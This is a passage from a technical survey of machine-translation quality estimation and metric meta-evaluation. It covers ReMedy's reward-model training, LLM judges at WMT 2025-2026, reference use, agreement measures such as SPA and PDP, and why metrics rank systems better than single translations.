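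Tan and Monz derived ReMedy's preferences from existing WMT ratings rather than by asking people to compare translations. They paired translations of the same source whose scores differed by at least 25 points for DA, but only 0.1 for MQM, where a punctuation error can matter. The loss includes a margin equal to the difference between the two human scores, so the model must score a good and a terrible translation further apart than two similar ones. Training also penalizes the model for any score above 3 or below −3. The main versions are fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a smaller one uses the encoder XLM-R.

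The table compares the 9-billion-parameter version with the best competing metric on each test set. Each score is the average of system-level and segment-level agreement with human judgments, in percent. Both metrics had access to reference translations.

| Test set | ReMedy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2022, MQM | 75.1 | 72.8 (fine-tuned PaLM 2) |
| WMT 2023, all ratings | 75.5 | 73.6 (xCOMET) |
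| WMT 2024, MQM | 72.9 | 72.1 (MetricX-24) |
| WMT 2024, ESA | 70.0 | 71.4 (MetricX-24) |

ReMedy led by less each year and lost on the 2024 ESA ratings, which cover nine language pairs instead of three. Tan and Monz trace the loss mostly to English-to-Hindi and English-to-Icelandic, and suspect that Gemma 2 had seen too little Hindi and Icelandic.

In Tan and Monz's ablations, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss ranked only 79.6% of system pairs correctly, and its scores drifted up to an average of 17. Adding a penalty on extreme scores lowered the average to 1.3 and raised accuracy to 90.9%. Raising all scores equally leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, which contradicts Tan and Monz's explanation that the scores drifted because raising them all lowers the loss. Widening the gap between the two translations' scores does lower it, and the formula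 doesn't constrain the average. A shift shared by all translations of a segment can't explain the low accuracy either, since the test compares systems on the same segments. Exaggerated gaps on a few segments may have dominated the systems' average scores, though the ablation doesn't test this.

The margin made little difference. Segment-level accuracy rose from 54.9% to 55.2%, while system-level accuracy fell to 89.8%. The last step maps the scores to between 0 and 1, with a separate setting for each language pair. This helps spread the scores out, but it also means that the same raw score can give different results. Of the two settings that Tan and Monz illustrate, one turns a raw score of 5 into 0.94 and the other turns it into more than 0.99. A user who needs a single threshold for all languages would have to undo this step.

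None of these ablations replaces the pairwise loss with regression. The nearest comparison is between the XLM-R version of ReMedy and COMET-22-DA, a regression metric built on the same encoder. On the three MQM language pairs of 2022, ReMedy led by 3.0 points at the system level and 0.9 at the segment level. On the thirteen DA pairs, it led by only 0.2 at each level. COMET-22-DA was trained only on DA ratings, while ReMedy's recipe also uses MQM, which could explain why ReMedy's advantage appears mainly on MQM. Moving from XLM-R to the largest Gemma model added 4.5 points to ReMedy's average on the MQM set, more than the XLM-R version's lead over COMET-22-DA.

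This leaves the choice of objective open. Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2018 that an estimator trained on ratings beat one trained on comparisons, but they collected the two kinds of judgment separately. ReMedy turns ratings into pairs, so its results aren't evidence that developers should ask people for comparisons. They do show that a reward-model objective can produce a very good metric if something keeps the scores in range. Tan and Monz also used ReMedy instead of xCOMET to choose training examples for a translation model. All five automatic metrics they reported rose, BLEU from 28.6 to 29.8 and the others by less than half a point, but no human judged the translations.

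### Prompted and reasoning estimators in 2026

Prompted judges have become a cheap alternative to training. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a WMT entry that uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Garland and Berger prompt the model for a score, without a list of errors or a justification, and include up to 20 segments from one system in each prompt to save tokens. They chose the prompt by how well its scores separated error-free segments from the rest, discarding prompts that did no better than COMETKiwi and xCOMET. Among the best candidates, they preferred one whose accuracy changed little when the threshold moved, since the 2026 human scores might not match earlier ones. They submitted the system before official results existed.

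*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) describes TransRubric, a judge that checks a translation against a rubric, records the type and severity of each problem, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, TransRubric's segment-level agreement with people was 0.744 on WMT's 2026 data, compared with 0.736 for the same model in the organizers' own setup. Because this difference is small, the rubric's main benefit is probably the list of errors.

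Other judges compare translations instead of scoring them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) shows a model two translations and asks it to pick the more accurate one, regardless of which is labeled A. Such a judge can't score a translation in isolation, and comparing every pair among ten translations takes 45 calls to the model.

Reinforcement learning can also train the estimator itself. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) treats a small language model as a policy that outputs a list of error types, a short explanation and a score. The model writes several of these evaluations for each translation, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. If the human score is 65 and the model writes 50, one part of the reward is 1 − |50 − 65| / 100 = 0.85. A second part is 0.5, because the scores fall into neighbouring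 bands (31 to 50 and 51 to 70). If the annotators found a mistranslation and a fluency error and the model lists only the mistranslation, the part for error types is 1/2. Further parts reward an explanation for being a suitable length and resembling a model-written one.

Sindhujan and colleagues built a data set of 5,000 English-to-Malayalam translations. Three annotators scored each translation and left short remarks on its errors. Sindhujan and colleagues report better results than larger language models and leading encoder-based estimators. However, when they used the remarks to build the reward, they also included them in the prompt. An estimator in ordinary use would have no such remarks, so this result doesn't show how well the method works on unseen text.

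### What a reference adds

Given the reference "Thursday's meeting has been postponed", an estimator can catch the error "cancelled" by comparing two English words, without having to translate *rinviata*. A reference can also resolve an ambiguity in the source sentence. The cleanest way to measure the benefit is to run the same design with and without a reference. The table below shows average agreement with people, in percent, for such comparisons. The measures changed between years, so only figures within a row are comparable.

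| Design and test | With reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ReMedy, WMT 2022 (MQM) | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| ReMedy, WMT 2023 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| ReMedy, WMT 2024 (MQM) | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| MetricX-24, WMT 2024 (MQM) | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| MetricX-25, WMT 2025 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| TASER (prompts OpenAI's o3), WMT 2025 | 69.8 | 66.6 |

References helped every time, by between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Lavie and colleagues put "References Still Help" in the subtitle of their 2025 report, partly because simple reference-based metrics did unexpectedly well. At the segment level, the character-matching metric chrF scored 0.554, while GPT-4.1, judging without references, scored 0.489. But at the system level GPT-4.1 was among the best, scoring 0.849 compared with 0.789 for chrF.

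The benefit of a reference depends on its quality. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the human reference ranked first in the human evaluation with three in which it ranked in the middle. The system-level correlation of chrF and BLEU with human scores was about 0.15 lower in the second group, while that of some small language models judging without references was up to 0.20 higher. References can't have affected those models, so their gain must come from other differences between the groups. The three pairs with weaker references translate into Russian, Chinese and German, which small models probably handle better than Icelandic or Estonian. Reference-based metrics did worse on these pairs even though many other judges did better.

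Poor references are becoming common. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that a human reference ranked first in five of six MQM evaluations from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Annotators marked errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the evaluation. They then deliberately damaged references, left the translations unchanged, and checked whether the scores fell. When they replaced names in the reference with other names, chrF gave the translation a higher score in 98% of cases, and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. The chrF figure is odd because a wrong name should reduce the overlap with the translation. GPT-5.5 made the replacements and may also have reworded other parts of the text.

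For 2026, WMT supplied post-edited or automatically generated references for some languages, and the ranking changed. In the official results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 at the segment level without a reference, while COMET-22 and chrF scored 0.610 and 0.601 with references. A strong judge no longer needs a reference to beat these older metrics. But leaving out the reference is not an advantage in itself, since COMETKiwi and a judge based on Llama 3.3 also worked without one and scored only 0.426 and 0.510.

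### An estimator is also a translation system

Deutsch and colleagues object to reference-free scores on more fundamental grounds. A translation system takes a source x and looks for a good output y. A reference-free metric M(x, y) uses the same two texts, so it defines a translation system of its own, which outputs whatever y gets the highest score:

g(x) = argmax M(x, y), taken over all possible outputs y

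If M is the measure of progress, the best possible system is already known, and research becomes a search for ways to maximize M. Systems that resemble g score well, and a translation better than g(x) is penalized for differing from it. With a reference-based metric, a system can't search directly for the highest-scoring translation at test time, because it doesn't have the reference.

Deutsch and colleagues tested this on WMT's 2019 data with two translation metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so an ordinary search with that model finds outputs that score very well. For a German sentence about a man with a *Kater*, which can mean a hangover or a tomcat, the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6. For COMET-QE, they took many candidates from one system and kept the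 one with the highest score. From German to English, this raised the COMET-QE score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the competition. The selected translations were often only average or worse by reference-based metrics.

In another test, the researchers used the outputs each metric scored highest as references and measured how closely every system's output resembled them. This similarity correlated with the metrics' own scores at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. A high score therefore largely meant that a system's output was close to the metric's highest-scoring output. The researchers recommend using such metrics to diagnose systems but not to measure progress.

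The mathematical part of the argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. A perfect bilingual judge's scores would also be a function of x and y, and the highest-scoring output would be a perfect translation. The objection matters only where the metric is wrong about the outputs it scores highest, and that has to be tested by experiment. The experiments here relied on other automatic metrics because new human ratings were too expensive. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, was also less biased against human translations than Prism-src. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of Prism-src found no evidence that its preference for similar systems distorted how it ranked them.

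In 2025, a University of Amsterdam team submitted one model to WMT both as a translation system and as a metric that scores a translation by its average token probability. As a metric, it ranked last among the official primary entries, with an overall agreement of 0.465.

A reward model is meant to be searched in this way. RLHF moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model rates highly, so unlimited training would lead roughly to g(x). Ordinary agreement tests are weak evidence about the quality of g(x), because most of the systems whose outputs they use did not search for it.

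### Reference answers for judges and reward models

A reward model can take a reference answer as part of x without any change to the mathematics, since it still compares y₁ with y₂. ReMedy's Gemma versions do this by placing the human translation in the request as a "template".

Tan and Monz also tried a general reward model, Skywork-RM, on translation, and gave it references too. It was trained on 80,000 preference pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, of which at least 1,000 mentioned translation. On the 2023 data it averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of MetricX-23 (72.7%). But on the 2022 MQM data it was well behind COMET-22-DA (65.2% against 68.7%), and on the 2024 MQM data it came last of eight. Tan and Monz didn't run it without references, so we can't tell how much the references helped.

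A judge may rely too much on the reference. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which LLM evaluators relied heavily on the reference and made little use of the source. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that presents the reference only as supporting evidence and tells the judge to assess the translation against the source and not to penalize legitimate differences from the reference.

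The same precaution makes sense for assistants, whose answers can differ far more than translations do. A mathematics problem may have a single correct result that a judge can look up, but a request for advice has many good answers, and scoring them against one sample answer could penalize the others. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 to accept the source, the reference or both. A reward model trained the same way could use a reference answer where a reliable one exists and do without it elsewhere.

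## How agreement between metrics and people is measured

The agreement scores in the previous section come from several measures, and the choice of measure can greatly change a metric's rank. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) ranked 18 metrics on WMT's 2022 English-to-German data. GEMBA with GPT-4 came first by one formula, fifteenth by another and sixth by a third, although all three count how often a metric and people put two translations in the same order. Researchers call testing metrics against human judgments meta-evaluation. WMT has changed its formulas repeatedly, usually after someone found that the old ones rewarded the wrong thing.

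### Three measures on one example

Suppose systems A and B translate the same three segments, and both people and a metric score the results from 0 to 100.

| Segment | People: A | People: B | Metric: A | Metric: B | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 75 | No |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 65 | No |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| Average | 70 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70 | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. At the system level there is only one pair, A and B, and the metric orders it correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. At the segment level it orders one pair out of three correctly. The mistakes on segments 1 and 2 go in opposite directions and cancel out in the averages.

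Kendall's tau contains the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. If C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in the opposite order, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

which gives (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33 for the three segments.

Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each translation's human score h is plotted against its metric score m:

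r = Σ (h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ (h − h̄)² · Σ (m − m̄)²)

Here h̄ and m̄ are the average scores. Over all six translations r is 0.53, which seems fairly high given that the metric scored the worse translation higher two times out of three. The section on grouping below explains why.

### Outlier systems

One very bad system can make a poor metric look excellent. Suppose people give four good systems average scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 73, 72, 71 and 70. The order is exactly reversed, so the Pearson correlation is −1. Adding a fifth system that gets 20 from both raises the correlation to 0.996, because almost all the variation is now between the bad system and the other four.

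Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn exposed this problem in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) and suggested comparing systems in pairs instead. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) did so, comparing only systems from the same evaluation campaign, which people had judged under equal conditions. It gave a second reason to avoid correlation: a metric's scale can differ between language pairs, so score differences from several language pairs shouldn't be combined in one calculation. WMT used pairwise accuracy to rank metrics at the system level from 2021 to 2023.

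In the example with five systems, pairwise accuracy is 40%, because the metric correctly ranks only the four pairs, out of ten, that include the bad system. That figure is far less misleading than 0.996, but the bad system still raises it from zero, because an easy pair counts as much as a close one.

### Ties

Two translations often deserve the same score. In the 2022 English-to-German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same segment had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Regression metrics almost never produce ties. COMET-22 gave equal scores to 1.3% of the pairs, while GEMBA with GPT-4, which uses only a small set of values, did so for 70%. (At the system level the problem hardly arises, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes, because averages over many translations are rarely equal.)

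None of WMT's versions of Kendall's tau gave a metric credit for predicting a tie correctly. Let T_m be the number of pairs that are tied only in the metric's scores. From 2017 to 2020 WMT used

(C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m)

This formula counts a tie by the metric as a mistake and ignores every pair that people scored equally. Suppose people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four equal translations. The formula gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.

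Breaking ties at random could even raise the score of a metric that had many of them. When Deutsch and colleagues did this with a metric called MaTESe, its score on this formula rose from −0.46 to about 0.15.

The version that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 had a different fault. It is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, and WMT left such segments out of the average. Giving equal scores to all translations of a difficult segment therefore kept that segment from counting against a metric. Deutsch and colleagues did this deliberately with Metric-X, the best metric of 2022 by their own measure, and rounding its scores into a few bins raised its correlation by a wide margin. MaTESe had benefited from the same loophole unintentionally. It scored 0.281 on 773 segments, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270 on 1,133 segments, but Metric-X scored 0.296 on the same 773.

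Their repair is a version of pairwise accuracy that counts ties:

accuracy with ties = (C + T_hm) / (number of pairs)

where T_hm is the number of pairs that both the metric and people scored as equal. The first metric in the example now gets 14/15 and the second 9/15. This would be unfair to regression metrics, which might give two flawless translations 0.912 and 0.907. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added *tie calibration*. For each metric, a program tries many thresholds ε, treats any two scores less than ε apart as a tie, and keeps the ε that gives the highest accuracy.

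In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024), Perrella, Proietti and colleagues object to choosing the tie threshold ε on the same test set that is used to rank the metrics. They found that WMT's procedure favoured metrics with continuous scores. A likely reason is that adjusting ε can give these metrics almost any proportion of ties, but can't do so for a metric with only ten possible scores. Deutsch and colleagues defend the choice as a way to compare metrics fairly, but in their own data the best threshold changed between years. In Chinese to English, 23% of translation pairs were ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year did not suit the other. A developer who uses a metric on new text has no human scores for finding the right threshold.

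Accuracy with ties also has a misleading scale. On the 2022 English-to-German data, a dummy metric that predicted a tie for every pair scored 53.4%, while the best real metric scored 60.5%. A segment-level accuracy of 55% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many ties the human scores contain.

Calibration adds ties mostly between translations the metric scores highly, so it partly tests whether a metric can detect when neither translation has an error. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested this ability directly in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* and found that metrics often over- or underestimated translation quality.

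### Grouping by segment

With M segments and N systems there are N × M translations, and a researcher has to decide which of them to compare with each other. Pooling puts them all into one calculation. Grouping by segment calculates the agreement separately for the N translations of each segment and then averages the results:

(1/M) Σⱼ agreement(h₁ⱼ … h_Nⱼ, m₁ⱼ … m_Nⱼ)

In the opening example, grouping by segment gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Pooling the segments produces 15 pairs. The metric orders 8 of them correctly and 3 incorrectly, and the other 4 are tied in either the metric's scores or the human scores, but not both. Tau is then (8 − 3)/15 = +0.33. Seven of the eight correct pairs compare translations of different segments. The metric's average was lowest on segment 2, which people also scored lowest, so pooling gives the metric credit for scoring the difficult segment low, even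 though it gave the worse translation of that segment the higher score.

When translations of different sentences are pooled, a trained metric's scores can correlate with human ones even if it doesn't evaluate the translations. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that lowers the score of any translation with many names. If sentences full of names are harder to translate, its scores will correlate with human ones. This doesn't help the metric rank translations of the same segment, because they all contain roughly the same names.

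To test how much this matters, Perrella and colleagues trained a metric that uses only the source text. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, it ranked fourth with pooling, ahead of GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors. With grouping by segment, the source-only metric fell to last and GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. Grouping by system doesn't help, because each system's translations still come from many different source texts.

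In 2021 and 2023, WMT pooled translations of different segments, on the grounds that grouping them by segment gives only a partial view. By 2025 it was grouping by segment. Only pooling tests whether a score means the same thing for different sources, which it must if a fixed threshold decides what to publish. Even a guess about how hard the source is to translate has some value for that use. A fair test could keep the pooling but require the metric to beat one that sees only the source. Grouping is the better match for best-of-n selection and for reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same request.

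### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full marks for a lucky guess between two equally good systems, and none for an unlucky one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which asks whether the metric is as sure as people are:

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

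Each p comes from a significance test of whether system A is better than system B. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the segment-level score differences (A minus B) at random and counts how often their average is at least as high as the real one. A p near 0 is strong evidence for A, near 1 is strong evidence for B, and 0.5 is no evidence either way.

In the opening example, the differences in human scores are 10, −10 and 10. Four of the eight possible combinations of signs give an average at least as high as the observed one, so p_human is 0.5. The metric's differences are −5, 5 and 10, and three of the eight combinations give an average at least as high, so p_metric is 0.375. SPA is therefore 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Hard accuracy was 1, although the three segments provide no real evidence that A is better.

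Suppose instead that people clearly favour A, with a p of 0.01, while one metric has a p of 0.49 and another 0.51. Hard accuracy gives the first metric 1 and the second 0 for practically the same result, while SPA gives them 0.52 and 0.50. SPA is therefore less noisy, and it also produces fewer ties between metrics. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so hard accuracy can take only 92 values. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested 31 metrics on the 2022 English-to-German data. System-level Kendall's tau, which is nearly equivalent to hard accuracy, gave only 14 different values, while SPA gave 31. Differences between metrics were significant for 306 of the 465 pairs under SPA, compared with 196 under tau.

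WMT adopted SPA in 2024. For 2025, Lavie and colleagues calculated both SPA and hard accuracy and sorted the metrics into clusters, starting a new cluster whenever a metric was significantly worse than one already in the current cluster. SPA produced 20 clusters and hard accuracy produced 10. No metric's score changed by more than 0.033 between the two measures, and the order stayed much the same, so SPA mainly showed which small differences were reliable. The clusters need some caution, because this procedure can separate two metrics that don't differ significantly.

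Gao and colleagues call SPA a heuristic, because a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real. The p-value also depends on the number of segments in the test. With enough segments, even a tiny difference between two systems pushes p close to 0 or 1, and SPA reduces to hard accuracy. Separating more pairs of metrics is also not enough reason to choose a measure. On the same 2022 data, system-level Pearson correlation separated 355 pairs, more than SPA did, even though outliers distort it.

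### What a difference in scores means

A developer whose new system gains 0.01 COMET points needs to know whether people would agree that it is better. To estimate this, Lavie and colleagues tested whether human scores differed significantly (p below 0.05) for each pair of systems in the 2025 data. They then fitted a curve that predicts the probability of a significant difference in human scores from the difference in metric scores. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. Their threshold is the difference in metric scores at which the predicted probability reaches 80%.

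They also repeated the analysis with significance tests on the metric's own scores. The table shows both thresholds for five metrics.

| Metric | Significant difference in human scores | Significant difference in the metric's scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.048 | 0.0046 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

A gain of one BLEU point would usually pass a significance test on BLEU, but it would take a gain of about three points to be reasonably confident that human scores differ too. For COMETKiwi, the second threshold is ten times the first. A significance test on metric scores shows only that the metric would probably rank the two systems the same way on other segments, and a biased metric can be consistently wrong. Researchers often treat half a BLEU point as a real improvement, but that is too small a gain to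 pass even the significance test on BLEU.

These thresholds are rough. Lavie and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs to obtain them, but *XQ-MEval* found bias across languages, so the right threshold for Icelandic may be wrong for Japanese. A statistically significant difference may also be too small for a reader to notice. If WMT had collected human scores for ten times as many segments, smaller differences would have been significant and the thresholds would have been lower. Lavie and colleagues offer the thresholds to help researchers get a feeling for the newer metrics, and warn that they don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

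### Counting large differences more

Pairwise accuracy treats a misplaced comma and a reversed meaning alike if each decides which of two translations is better. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to correct this. For every two translations of the same segment, let d_h be the difference between their human scores and d_m the difference between their metric scores. Then

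PDP = Σ d_h d_m / √(Σ d_h² · Σ d_m²)

where the sums run over all pairs in all segments. This is the Pearson correlation of the differences, with each pair entered in both orders so that the result doesn't depend on which system comes first. PDP never compares translations of different segments, so guessing a segment's difficulty earns nothing.

In the opening example, the product d_h d_m is −50 for each of the two comparisons the metric got wrong and 100 for the one it got right. These sum to 0, so PDP is 0.

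Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics from MQM annotations to see what accuracy with ties and PDP each reward. Each metric detected one category of error perfectly and ignored the rest. A metric's accuracy with ties correlated more strongly with how common its category was (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how many points annotators deducted for a typical error of that kind (0.30). For PDP, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.74 respectively.

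They also treated two further rounds of human annotation from 2023 as metrics. For English to German, PDP ranked them first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. This favours PDP if we assume people still judged these translations more accurately than any metric did.

PDP reintroduces a weakness of Pearson correlation, since a single extreme score can change it a lot. In the researchers' noise tests, PDP was more robust than accuracy to random errors spread over all the scores, but less robust to one outlier. They suggest clipping extreme scores, though human scores on a 0 to 100 scale are already bounded.

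The 2026 competition adopted PDP for segments and kept SPA for systems. According to *Hy-MT3*, the official ranking averages the two, and the PDP is "screen-based". WMT showed annotators three translations at a time, so presumably only translations from the same screen are paired. If so, both scores in a pair come from the same person, and how strict that person is doesn't affect the result. But a rater who spreads scores over the whole scale still influences the result more than one who stays between 70 and 90. The 2026 segment-level scores can't be compared with those for 2025, which used accuracy with ties.

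### Agreement on marked errors

Estimators that highlight errors instead of giving a score need a different measure. In 2025, WMT counted the characters that both the system and the annotator had marked, with half credit where they disagreed about severity. For 2026, WMT planned to match each predicted error with at most one human error and to give a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one (WMT, 2026).

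Suppose an annotator marks "cancelled" as a major error and "directer" as a minor one, and the estimator marks only "was cancelled", also as major. Nine of the 13 characters it marked are right, so its precision is 0.69. It found all of the major error and none of the minor one, which has a quarter of the weight, so its recall is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.74. With equal weights, missing "directer" would have cut recall to 0.5.

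### Human ratings saved

All the measures so far ask how well a metric could replace people. Gao and colleagues ask instead how many human ratings it could save if people and the metric worked together. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, has people rate a few segments and the metric score many more. The estimated difference between systems A and B is

λ · (metric difference on the unrated segments) + (human difference − λ · metric difference) on the rated segments

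where each difference is A's average minus B's, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose people rate 100 segments and put A ahead by 3 points. The metric puts A ahead by 5 points on the same segments and by 4 on 900 others, so the 100 segments apparently favour A slightly. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of A's lead is 0.5 × 4 + (3 − 0.5 × 5) = 2.5 points. If the metric favoured A by an extra 10 points on every segment, they would appear in both metric differences and cancel out. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the metric is.

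If the unrated segments greatly outnumber the rated ones, the best choice of λ reduces the estimate's variance by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation, across segments, between the human difference and the metric difference for the two systems. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). A PPSR of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer human ratings would give an equally precise result. Because r is squared, a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the ratings, and saving half takes a correlation of about 0.7. In the opening example, r is −0.19, which saves about 4%.

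Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from six WMT data sets. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone. With few rated segments, however, the standard significance test found too many differences that weren't there, so they recommend a permutation test instead.

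The method assumes that the rated segments are a random sample. WMT's 2025 human evaluation covered only the half of the segments that systems had translated most differently, so it did not meet this assumption. WMT's plan to rate weaker systems less often in 2026 creates a similar problem. An organizer who wants to save ratings in both ways would have to correct for how the segments were chosen.

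Although PPSR is meant for comparing systems, it ranked metrics much as segment-level measures do, especially PDP. A constant bias towards one system ruins a metric's SPA, but prediction-powered evaluation removes that bias, so PPSR depends on how well the metric follows the differences between systems' human scores from segment to segment. PPSR also ignores the direction of the relationship. A metric that reliably gave worse translations higher scores could save many human ratings, because λ would be negative, but using it as a reward would train a policy to translate badly.

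## Why metrics rank systems better than single translations

In WMT's 2025 competition, GPT-4.1 scored highest at judging which of two translation systems is better. But it did worse than chrF, which only matches characters against a reference, at ordering different translations of the same segment. Researchers had seen this gap before, in translation and elsewhere. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that automatic metrics were reasonable guides to the quality of whole text-generation systems but unreliable for single sentences.

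### The results of 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters in 2025. The main table omits the three that covered only three language pairs. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with references, using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for systems and accuracy with ties for segments.

| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with references | 0.846 | 0.549 |
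| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

YiSi-1 compares the translation with the reference using word vectors from a pretrained encoder. The two sentinels are metrics that the organizers withhold information from. If a sentinel does well, the test is probably too easy or rewards the wrong thing.

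The two columns have different scales, as the source-only sentinel shows. It gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it can't rank anything, yet it gets 0.509 for systems. Its 0.193 for segments is the share of pairs that people scored equally. A metric that produced random numbers would almost never give two translations the same score, so it would be right about half of the remaining 81% of pairs and score about 0.40, which is higher than Claude 4's score.

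Claude 4 probably gave many translations of the same segment equal scores, which count as mistakes under this measure whenever people preferred one of the translations. It is very unlikely to be worse than random at judging translations, since it ranked systems so well. The translation-only sentinel, a regression model with finely graded scores, beat GPT-4.1 on segments even though it doesn't read the source.

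Lavie and colleagues call the strong results of chrF and similar metrics surprising and suggest several possible causes: they chose source texts that were hard to translate, used paragraphs instead of sentences as segments, which left fewer segments, and included more languages, with a wider range of translation quality. These changes could well have hurt metrics trained on older data, but they don't explain as well why general language models judged systems so accurately and segments so badly.

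The surprise disappeared in 2026. The table shows official results for eight language pairs, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. The segment-level measure is now Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP).

| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Judge based on Llama 3.3 | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
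| xCOMET XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best LLM judges now lead at both the system and segment levels, and their advantage over chrF is larger for segments. Compact open models are also competitive evaluators, according to the title of the organizers' report, listed by Machine Translate.

Part of the reversal may come from the new formula, since PDP penalizes a judge less for a tie than accuracy with ties does. But WMT also changed the languages, the annotation method and the kind of reference, and the judges are newer models. Ties also can't fully explain the reversal, because the judge based on Llama 3.3 ranked systems about as well as chrF in 2026 but was still clearly worse on segments.

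### What averaging removes

Suppose system A's translation is 4 points better than system B's on every segment. A metric scores each translation with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 20. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28. If the metric also has a constant bias of b points towards B, the probability that A gets the higher average over n segments is

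Φ((4 − b) √n / 28.3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Segments | No bias | Bias of 5 towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 49% |
| 100 | 92% | 36% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 0.02% |

A metric that is barely better than chance at comparing two translations of one segment will almost always rank the two systems correctly when its scores are averaged over enough segments, provided its errors don't favor either system. If its errors favor the worse system enough to reverse the ranking, averaging over more segments makes the wrong ranking more likely.

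Averaging also works less well when errors on different segments are correlated. If the errors in the score differences have a correlation of just 0.01, the metric is right 90% of the time with 400 segments, down from 99.8%. Even unlimited segments would raise this only to 92%. Such a correlation could arise if the metric slightly overrates B's style wherever it appears. Bias across languages causes a similar problem. *XQ-MEval* found that averages over several languages disagreed with human judgment.

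In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) used this reasoning to explain how a metric can be more accurate than people. They treated human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but consistent. They used data from WMT's 2016 to 2019 evaluations, covering 261 systems translating into English and 1,324 pairs of systems to compare. They repeatedly resampled the data to estimate how often each metric picked the worse system, and how much of that error came from bias and how much from noise.

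| Estimator | Total error | From noise in the human labels | From the metric's bias | From the metric's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
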